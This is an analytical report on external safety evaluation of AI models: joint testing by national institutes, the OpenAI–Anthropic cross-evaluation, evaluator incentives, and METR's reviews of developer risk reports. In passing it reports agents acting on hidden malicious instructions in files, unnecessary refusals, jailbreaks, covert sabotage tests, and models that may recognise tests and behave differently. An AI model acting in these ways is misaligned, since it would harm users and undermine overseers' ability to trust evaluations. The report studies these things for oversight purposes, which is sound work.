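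Kenya may have had more influence over the results than this suggests. Two AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, but Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rates from judgments made by staff from the participating institutes in their own languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The AI judges were more lenient for most languages. When a Kenyan reviewer overruled a lenient AI judge, the published pass rate for Kiswahili fell.

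But the reviewers had to apply Singapore's definitions. In some tasks, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The agent failed if it carried out that instruction, but also if it refused the whole request. A reviewer who thought refusing was the safer response still had to record a failure. The power to set such definitions, or framework authority, could affect a pass rate more than ten extra tasks would.

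The AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, but do not claim that this caused the errors. In the second exercise, Japan was one of the leaders, yet the automated scorer was least accurate in Japanese, disagreeing with humans 18.9% of the time, so having more authority does not guarantee that a scoring tool will work in the leader's own language.

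### What the documents leave out

Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so the other seven institutes' roles are unknown. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or preferred to specialize in languages.

Official accounts can disagree even about who led an exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, alongside the UK and Singapore. Adan and colleagues coded Japan as a contributor that did not run models. If Japan did lead, the finding that leaders always ran the models does not hold for the third exercise, unless Japan ran some that the reports do not mention.

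The categories are also broad. France and Kenya both count as having designed new parts of the third exercise. France contributed 13 fraud tasks from an existing benchmark and ran its own variations of the tests, while Kenya wrote its tasks from scratch and ran no tests. The coding records these differences, but the totals don't show some of them.

A record of roles doesn't show whether any contributor changed a conclusion, and the network has not published drafts or comments that might show this. A list of the changes each institute proposed, with the leaders' reasons for accepting or rejecting them, would be better evidence. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

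Participants in the third exercise also had little reason to fight over the results. Its purpose was to improve testing methods, and the report identifies the models only by letters, so no developer's reputation depended on the outcome. If the institutes had been deciding whether a named model was safe, the leaders might have been less willing to share control over the scoring, and the contributors might have wanted a share more.

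### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more equal arrangement in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave the other access through its public API and relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results to avoid serious misunderstandings, then published separate reports on August 27.

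In their joint evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the conclusions about the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) presents Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI (2025) presents its own. The companies did not publish a joint verdict, so they did not have to agree on one.

The two reports show how much a conclusion can depend on who designs the test. OpenAI asked questions intended to provoke false answers and found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. Anthropic looked for unnecessary refusals in simulated high-stakes situations and found more in OpenAI's o3 (about 4% of conversations) than in Claude Sonnet 4 (less than 1%). Both findings can be true, because the tests measure different things. But a reader who saw only one report would get the wrong idea about which company's models were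 more likely to refuse.

Tools built for one company's models can also distort results for another's. Anthropic ran many of its tests with software designed for Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of all conversations. The setup could also make Claude look more dangerous, as in a test of whether models could secretly sabotage a task, where the Claude models succeeded more often. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's models being less capable in Anthropic's setup, which did not preserve their hidden reasoning between turns.

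OpenAI had a similar problem with an automated grader in one of its jailbreak tests. The Claude models initially scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures, they found that grading errors accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI reported this, although it weakened a result that favored its own models. Anthropic had no authority over the grader, so a fair conclusion depended on OpenAI being willing to check the grades.

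Each company had some protection because the evaluation was reciprocal. A developer can usually cut off access for an evaluator that has nothing comparable to withhold. Here, each company designed its own tests and controlled the infrastructure for the other's, so if either had demanded the right to edit the other's report, it could have expected the same demand in return.

The same arrangement could lead both companies to go easy on each other. Suppose that publishing a damaging finding raises a company's credibility by 3 and lowers its competitor's by 5. If both publish one, each loses 2 overall, so both would be better off agreeing not to publish. The reports show no sign of such an agreement. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were easier to jailbreak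 than its reasoning models in some tests. Both also published results favorable to the other. Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI found that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

The companies risked fairly little by being candid, however, because the models had been public for some time and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. Neither company showed the other an unreleased model, and Anthropic could not use its tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. It's unclear whether they would have been as open about a model whose launch depended on the result.

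Each company chose which of its own tests to run, and neither could see what the other left out. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, though some tests explored unfamiliar behavior. Anthropic said the work had helped it improve its tests, but it expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much coordination. It thought that publishing test materials might work better on a large scale.

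METR and Apollo cannot offer access to frontier models of their own in exchange, because they have none. A government can offer other things in return, but it would not face the same test.

### Influence through expertise and agendas

Contributors may have more influence over future evaluations than over the current one. In the third exercise, the institutes discussed and agreed on which parts of the tools' code to translate. Drawing on lessons from the second exercise, they also used two AI judges instead of one and asked reviewers for more detailed comments. A contributor that noticed a flaw in one exercise could therefore help change how the next one was run.

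The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The third exercise also suggested this, partly because of reviewers from institutes that had run no models. The guide gives no source for the recommendation, so it is plausible but unproven that these reviewers influenced it.

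The US case is better documented. CAISI hosted the network's December 2025 meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the consensus reached there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. CAISI also said it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. An agency has reason to exaggerate its influence when addressing its own government, but the guide supports the claim, since it builds mainly on a NIST document, AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers readers to it. The US thus had a large effect on the network's methods despite taking no part in its most recent published exercise.

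Other members have influence too. The UK became the network's coordinator around the time it changed its name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The guide also names the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as software that comes with many benchmarks. New evaluators with little money will probably start with those benchmarks, so the choice of which to include can affect what they measure.

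An institute can help set the agenda without running any models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three papers that members wrote on unresolved questions. Canada, which is not recorded as having run models in the joint tests, wrote the one on what information evaluators should share. Singapore and France wrote the others. Writing such a paper requires expertise and staff time but hardly any computing power, so Kenya should be able to do it too.

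Adan and colleagues propose more direct forms of influence. Each participant would lead the evaluation of at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive its own model access and computing power. Participants would also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped to build. Separate publication seems the easiest of these to arrange, and it would let a contributor that disagreed with the leaders publish its own interpretation of the results. The network's guide would not help readers choose between the two interpretations, because it does not cover how to interpret results.

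## How dependence on developers affects evaluators' judgment

Even an evaluator that controls every word of its report has reasons to judge a developer leniently. It needs the developer to invite it back, and it may rely on the developer for free computing and for staff to answer its questions. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that several labs gave METR free model access for research, even when it was not running a specific evaluation.

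These incentives can affect a report without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose an evaluation involves ten close calls, and an impartial evaluator would be equally likely to decide each one for or against the developer. The chance that at least five go against the developer is 62%. If the evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with the developer lowers the chance of an unfavorable decision on each call to 40%, the chance of at least five falls to 37%. Each decision would still look reasonable, and the evaluator might not notice the pattern.

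### Shopping for a favorable rating

A developer can also bias what the public sees without influencing any evaluator. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how in a 2009 model of credit ratings. In the model, companies selling assets could collect several ratings and disclose only the best, so the published ratings were too high even though every rating agency was honest and right on average.

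Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 50, and each honest evaluator is equally likely to give it 40 or 60. A developer that gets two independent scores and publishes the higher one will report 55 on average. With four scores to choose from, the average is almost 59. If the evaluators were never wrong by more than two points, the average with four scores would be below 52. Shopping for evaluators therefore raises the published score most when evaluators disagree, which Skreta and Veldkamp expected for complex assets. Frontier models are at least as hard to assess. METR, for example, produced estimates of both 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

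*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) considers ratings shopping alongside two other problems: agencies may understate risk to win business, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can then make matters worse, because it gives sellers more ratings to choose from. A 2009 version of the paper found that two competing agencies served investors less well than one agency following the same rating policy.

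*The Credit Ratings Game* proposes three remedies: paying the agency before it offers a rating, requiring disclosure of every rating, and overseeing rating methods. For an unpaid evaluator, the equivalent of advance payment would be access for a fixed period that the developer could not cut short after seeing early results. Disclosing every rating would correspond to announcing every evaluation that a developer started, including any it abandoned.

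METR fits these models only partly. It charges no fee, so a lenient report earns it no money, and it publishes many of its findings itself. But developers still choose which evaluators to admit, and some readers probably don't ask who else tested a model. Companies could also leave METR's 2026 pilot silently after reading a private report, which gave them some of the power of a seller that can hide a bad rating.

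### Certifiers that reveal little

A certifier can also profit by telling the public very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in some markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

The earlier example of four equally likely safety levels shows why. Suppose the public rates any model without a certificate at level 1. If the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, certified models get the average rating of 2.5, so every developer would pay up to 1.5 for one. If the certifier instead reports each model's exact level, developers at levels 2, 3 and 4 would pay at most 1, 2 and 3. The most profitable single price is then 2, which only half of the developers would pay, so the certifier earns an average of 1 per developer, less than the 1.5 it could earn by giving everyone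 the same certificate.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas Bolton and colleagues found that competition can do harm. The findings probably differ because different parties control the results. Lizzeri's certifiers choose what to reveal about the sellers they test, while sellers in Bolton and colleagues' model can discard a rating they dislike. More evaluators would therefore help the public most if developers could not hide the evaluators' reports.

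Even without such a profit motive, a nonprofit may have a good reason to publish vague results. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) studies a certifier that wants only to inform the public. Participation is voluntary and costs the applicant something, so exact grades discourage mediocre applicants.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and certification costs a developer as much as losing 40 points of its rating. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. With a pass mark of 50 and no published scores, everyone above 50 applies, because passing raises their rating from 25 to 75. The public's average squared error in estimating quality is then about half what it is with exact scores, although the public learns less about the best models. If the certifier instead gives a plain pass to scores from 40 to 80 and publishes exact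 scores above 80, the error falls by almost half once more.

Environmental labels fit the prediction. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five of these used exact grades or more than a few levels. There were also five comparable mandatory labels, all of which used detailed grades.

METR's decision to anonymize findings in its pilot might therefore have informed the public more than a report that named companies but had fewer participants. Readers can't tell from vague findings alone whether an evaluator was protecting its relationships or trying to get more companies to take part. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) found that imprecise disclosure can even help a certifier resist bribes, by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

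But Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly on a single scale. They say their model does not suit tests in which one failure is enough to fail the product, such as checks for hazardous chemicals. Tests for catastrophic abilities are similar, since a single ability may make an AI model too dangerous even if it is safe in every other respect.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

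Some of the strongest evidence that auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with Gujarat's environmental regulator. It involved 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

Since 1996, the state had required such plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollution in the air and water. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average,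 while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the required measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
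| Repeat checks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants audited under the usual arrangement, which let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

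Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat checks 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors still reported readings just below the particle limit at 39% of plants, while the repeat checks found such readings at only 14%.

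Duflo and colleagues compared reports from audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of an auditor's bias, whatever its cause.

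About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

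The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found it less than 50% above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They expected the changes to reinforce one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still file a report that suited the plant. They also warned that the benefits might fade if the people doing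 the checks began to collude with auditors.

### How far Gujarat resembles AI testing

AI developers choose their evaluators much as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors. The record of audit firms that worked under both arrangements is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's good character alone. But the effect is probably not the same size for AI evaluators. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings in return for a fee, whereas an unpaid nonprofit is more likely to favor the developer when a judgment could reasonably go either way than to invent results.

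Repeat checks would also be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where auditors and checkers used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants. No equally settled method exists for measuring whether an AI model would resist human control. A second team could still score a random fifth of an evaluator's transcripts without seeing the original scores. Consistently more lenient scores from the original evaluator would be a warning sign, though they would not show which team was right. The second team should have little need for the developer's goodwill. The colleges in Gujarat were suitable because the rules prevented them from auditing those plants themselves.

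Random assignment requires someone with the power to impose it and enough auditors to choose from. The experiment had the regulator's backing, and 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Few organizations can test a frontier model in depth, and a new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting with a new client is expensive. A law could give someone the power to assign evaluators, but it could not fix the shortage of specialists.

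Central payment has the closest parallel in AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first contributions. An evaluator would then not depend on a single developer for its fee. But if each developer still chose its evaluator, it could choose a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that if the experiment had changed only the source of payment, plants would still have shopped for favorable auditors. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the Forum, since its members are the companies under evaluation.

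### A simulation of evaluator capture

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, published in October 2026, includes a simulation of evaluator capture, in which an evaluator comes to depend on revenue from the companies it ranks. The researchers switched on four changes together:

- Developers could submit a model up to ten times a round and keep the best score.
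- Paying developers got early information about how new benchmarks would weight different skills.
- Four of the six fictional developers got an allowance from a parent company to spend on submissions.
- The evaluator became a company that lived on submission fees and investment.

Repeated submissions inflate a model's best score even if the model never changes. With ten independent attempts, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true level, where the standard deviation measures the random error in one attempt. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

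In two pairs of 40-round runs in which language models made the developers' decisions, the four changes widened the gap between published scores and consumer satisfaction by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average, while the share of its budget spent on safety fell by about 2 points. Apex benefited from extra submissions and early information, so the changes did not reward safety.

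Two pairs of runs are too few to establish the size of the effects, or even their direction. Market concentration fell in both pairs, but it rose on average in 30 simulations that used fixed rules in place of language models. Neither result is statistically reliable. The researchers also made any effect easier to see by removing the usual delay in reporting scores and making the early information detailed enough for its effect to stand out from random variation.

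The simulation is even weaker evidence about evaluators' judgment, because none of the four changes makes the evaluator more lenient. Developers get higher scores by trying again and learning the rules early. It also has only one evaluator, with no reputation to lose and no duty to disclose conflicts of interest, so it leaves out the main forces that might keep a real evaluator honest. The simulation can suggest problems to look for, such as unreported repeat attempts, but it cannot show how common they are.

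### Funding rules and what they leave open

Evaluators' own rules deal mainly with money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says relying on many independent donors helps keep its evaluations trustworthy. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes described a less strict policy, under which METR was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, provided these donations made up less than half of its funding.

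METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Readers can then take the disclosed conflicts into account, but they still have to guess how much those conflicts affected the assessment.

Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee, because evaluators should be paid for their work as they are in established industries. It refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations it expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

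Apollo's rule prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but the developer can still decide whether to hire Apollo again. The Gujarat experiment dealt with both problems, because the plants controlled neither the fee nor the next assignment. METR doesn't charge a fee, but it also depends on developers to invite it back.

METR bans company funding but still accepts free tokens, a supply it calls "significant". Donors could pay for tokens for public models, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model that its developer refused to share. METR acknowledged, in discussing its 2026 pilot, that its need for good relations with companies can affect the terms it accepts.

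Evaluators are also connected to developers through their staff. According to Barnes, METR competes with frontier labs for talent. Some of its employees may therefore have friends at those labs or expect to apply to them one day. Apollo's recusal rule covers financial interests, but its published norms do not mention friendships or future jobs. The cooling-off periods that Charnock and colleagues propose would help, but they would make recruitment harder.

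Donors who fund research on catastrophic risks may be more impressed by alarming findings, which could push an evaluator in the opposite direction from its dependence on developers. The two pressures would not necessarily cancel out, since an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being lenient with the companies that give it access.

### Reputation for independence

The main reply to these worries is that an evaluator's reputation for independence is its most valuable asset. Developers invite outsiders partly to make their safety claims credible, and a report from an evaluator known for leniency would not help with that. Donors would also have little reason to support such an evaluator. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

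METR's dealings with Anthropic give this reply some support. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and had employee-like access to the company by October, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But this is one case, and the public might never hear about an evaluator that lost access after a harsh report.

Concern for reputation protects an evaluator's judgment only if people are likely to discover leniency. Suppose an evaluator values access to a developer's models at 40, and a harsh finding would raise the chance of losing that access by 5 percentage points, for an expected loss of 2. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose 30 in reputation if a lenient report were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss from leniency is 3, so the evaluator does better to report honestly. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 1.5,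 and leniency is the better choice for an evaluator that considers nothing else.

According to *The Credit Ratings Game*, credit rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in boom times, when more investors trust the ratings and failures that could damage an agency's reputation are less likely. A lenient AI evaluation may also go unnoticed for years if the danger it understates is rare. Concern for reputation should therefore discourage leniency more when others can soon check a claim, such as whether a safeguard resists jailbreaks, than when evaluators make predictions about loss of control.

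Evaluators would risk less by being honest if developers agreed to give them access to several future models and could not cancel because of a finding. If this reduced the added risk of losing access from 5 percentage points to 1, the expected loss from a harsh finding would be only 0.4. Even a 2% chance of exposure would then make leniency the worse choice.

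## Whether external findings change developers' safety decisions

An evaluator's honest report may not change anything, because the developer usually decides how to respond. But when someone else knows which choice is better, the developer has little control over the decision, even if it has the right to make it.

### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision that comes with having the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both look for a good project. The boss picks their own favorite if they learn enough, but if they learn nothing, they accept the subordinate's proposal as long as the two want similar enough things that it is better than doing nothing.

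Suppose a model has a serious flaw that the developer's staff would find 80% of the time and an evaluator would find 50% of the time, independently. The evaluator tells the developer something new only when it finds the flaw and the staff miss it, which happens 10% of the time. If the staff would find the flaw only 30% of the time, that figure rises to 35%.

Evaluators therefore have the most real authority over problems that developers have not found themselves, such as AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. When commenting on how Anthropic interprets its own data, METR has less new information to offer and has to rely on argument.

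Even when an evaluation gives a developer new information, the developer may not act on it if its interests differ from the evaluator's. Suppose a repair would require the developer to spend 3 units and would reduce its expected losses from harm by 1. The developer would ignore a private warning, but it would act on a public one if ignoring that warning would lose it more than 2 units through reduced trust.

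Aghion and Tirole also found that a boss who often overrules a subordinate discourages the subordinate from searching for information. Similarly, an evaluator that expected developers to ignore its advice would have less reason to spend weeks preparing it, unless, like METR, it also wrote for the public.

### Advice that a developer cannot check

OpenAI could confirm AISI's jailbreak by running it, but a developer can't confirm an evaluator's judgment about loss of control that way. It therefore has to ask why the evaluator gave that advice. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that advice that can't be verified becomes less informative as the adviser's interests diverge from the decision-maker's.

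Suppose a model's risk score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the evaluator knows it. The developer wants to spend one unit on safeguards for each point of risk, while the more cautious evaluator wants it to spend 10 units more than that. If the developer believed exact scores, an evaluator that found a risk of 50 would report 60. The developer would foresee this and stop believing exact scores.

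The evaluator can credibly communicate only whether the risk is above or below 30. The developer then spends 15 after a low report and 65 after a high one. At a risk of exactly 30, the evaluator would want the developer to spend 40, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport whether the risk is higher or lower than 30. If their preferred spending differed by 5 units, the evaluator could distinguish three levels of risk. If it differed by 25 or more, the developer would learn nothing and spend 50 whatever the evaluator said.

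In this example, a report of high risk covers a much wider range of risk levels than a report of low risk, so a cautious evaluator's warnings are less precise than its reassurances. The reverse would be true of an evaluator that wanted to please the developer. Evaluators can avoid this problem by providing evidence the developer can check, which is one reason a working attack is more persuasive than a general warning.

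Developers can also give findings more force by deciding in advance how they will respond. The UK's AI Security Institute aims in the long term to attach a set of tests to each dangerous capability and define beforehand which results would cross the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy once linked thresholds more tightly to action. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes external review in its rules for risk reports, but the company still judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

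### Recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could push the model past the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

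OpenAI had limited reviewers to recommending additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and it had to be able to carry out the recommendations within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The table gives METR's count of what OpenAI did.

| Subject of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
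| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR considered five of its urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI therefore implemented only three of the 11 less urgent ones.

Some of the changes affected ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline, so the result could largely determine whether OpenAI rated a model High. METR asked for more checks on the test. OpenAI corrected a version that had overstated performance, reran all the models, and added faulty procedures to the training data for its deliberately dangerous copy.

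The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore could not tell which results would have changed the rating.

OpenAI gave its own account in the model card, the technical document published with the model. It counted 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together, and said it had acted on 11. It explained why it declined three urgent ones:

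- It did not apply a technique that keeps the best of several attempts to every test, because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite the test's limitations, because no other test gave the same safety signal.
- It did not compare refusals by open and closed models, because its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless substitute tasks.

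The model card gives no reasons for declining the other eight, although METR says OpenAI explained its decisions on METR's recommendations privately.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ slightly. METR says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations, one more than METR counted. The extra one is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as adopted. The figures for urgent recommendations are harder to explain. OpenAI counted 12 across all the reviewers, and METR called six of its own urgent. That leaves six for the other reviewers, who made only five recommendations in total. The two organizations must have grouped or labeled some items differently.

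OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the copy deliberately made dangerous did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the model. The review improved the evidence for that conclusion, but nothing public suggests it changed the conclusion.

METR originally compared the published research paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI made METR remove the comparison because it considers the content of such drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the most direct evidence of what the review accomplished.

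### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show revisions more clearly, because METR reviewed two of the reports twice, once as it received them and once taking account of changes.

| Anthropic's report | METR's main criticism | Revision | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests might have missed misaligned behavior | Resolved two significant and six minor issues | None |
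| February 2026, automated research | Evidence did not support the conclusion | METR expected two corrections | None |
| August 2026, automated research | Models might already have crossed a warning threshold | None reported | METR still accepted that the risk was low |

Anthropic sent METR the sabotage risk report on February 11, 2026, six days after releasing Opus 4.6, so the review could not have affected that release. METR's main concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was that the model might recognize tests and behave differently in them. METR also pointed to misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught.

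Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised report on March 3, resolving two significant issues. The earlier version's argument had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, although other stages of training could also produce it. It had also not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

Anthropic changed METR's views too. METR had been concerned about how Anthropic checked whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic disclosed that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

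Both versions of the report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore relied partly on evidence from a release that it would ideally have informed.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. That would be a larger commitment than revising an argument. METR's list of resolved issues covers the report's text, so it does not show whether Anthropic followed this advice.

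The February report concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and relied heavily on their answers. The lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%", which could mean anything from almost no chance to nearly even odds. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.

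Anthropic reported that, in the end, no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, but dropped the objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also dropped a minor objection because it expected Anthropic to specify that the tool improvements were "modest".

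The other objections remained. METR pointed out that AI could dangerously accelerate research long before fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

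The August report did address acceleration short of full automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Covering this subject is consistent with a response to METR's criticism in May, although Anthropic could have done so for its own reasons.

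According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so when the report came out. METR's list of updates shows that it published its reviews of two sections of the report on October 20 and November 5. The report described the situation in mid-July, so readers learned of METR's doubts about the warning threshold more than three months later.

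### Anthropic's threshold announcement

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. It is met when the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). In a securities filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold. On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Five days later, Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold.

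Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's Ajeya Cotra had said that METR's findings and Anthropic's policy suggested the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR's influence is only one possible explanation for the timing. Anthropic's warning came before METR's publication. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, says that the earlier filing also concerned future models and that Anthropic was still evaluating the data. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on November 5 that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, so it was already considering the question.

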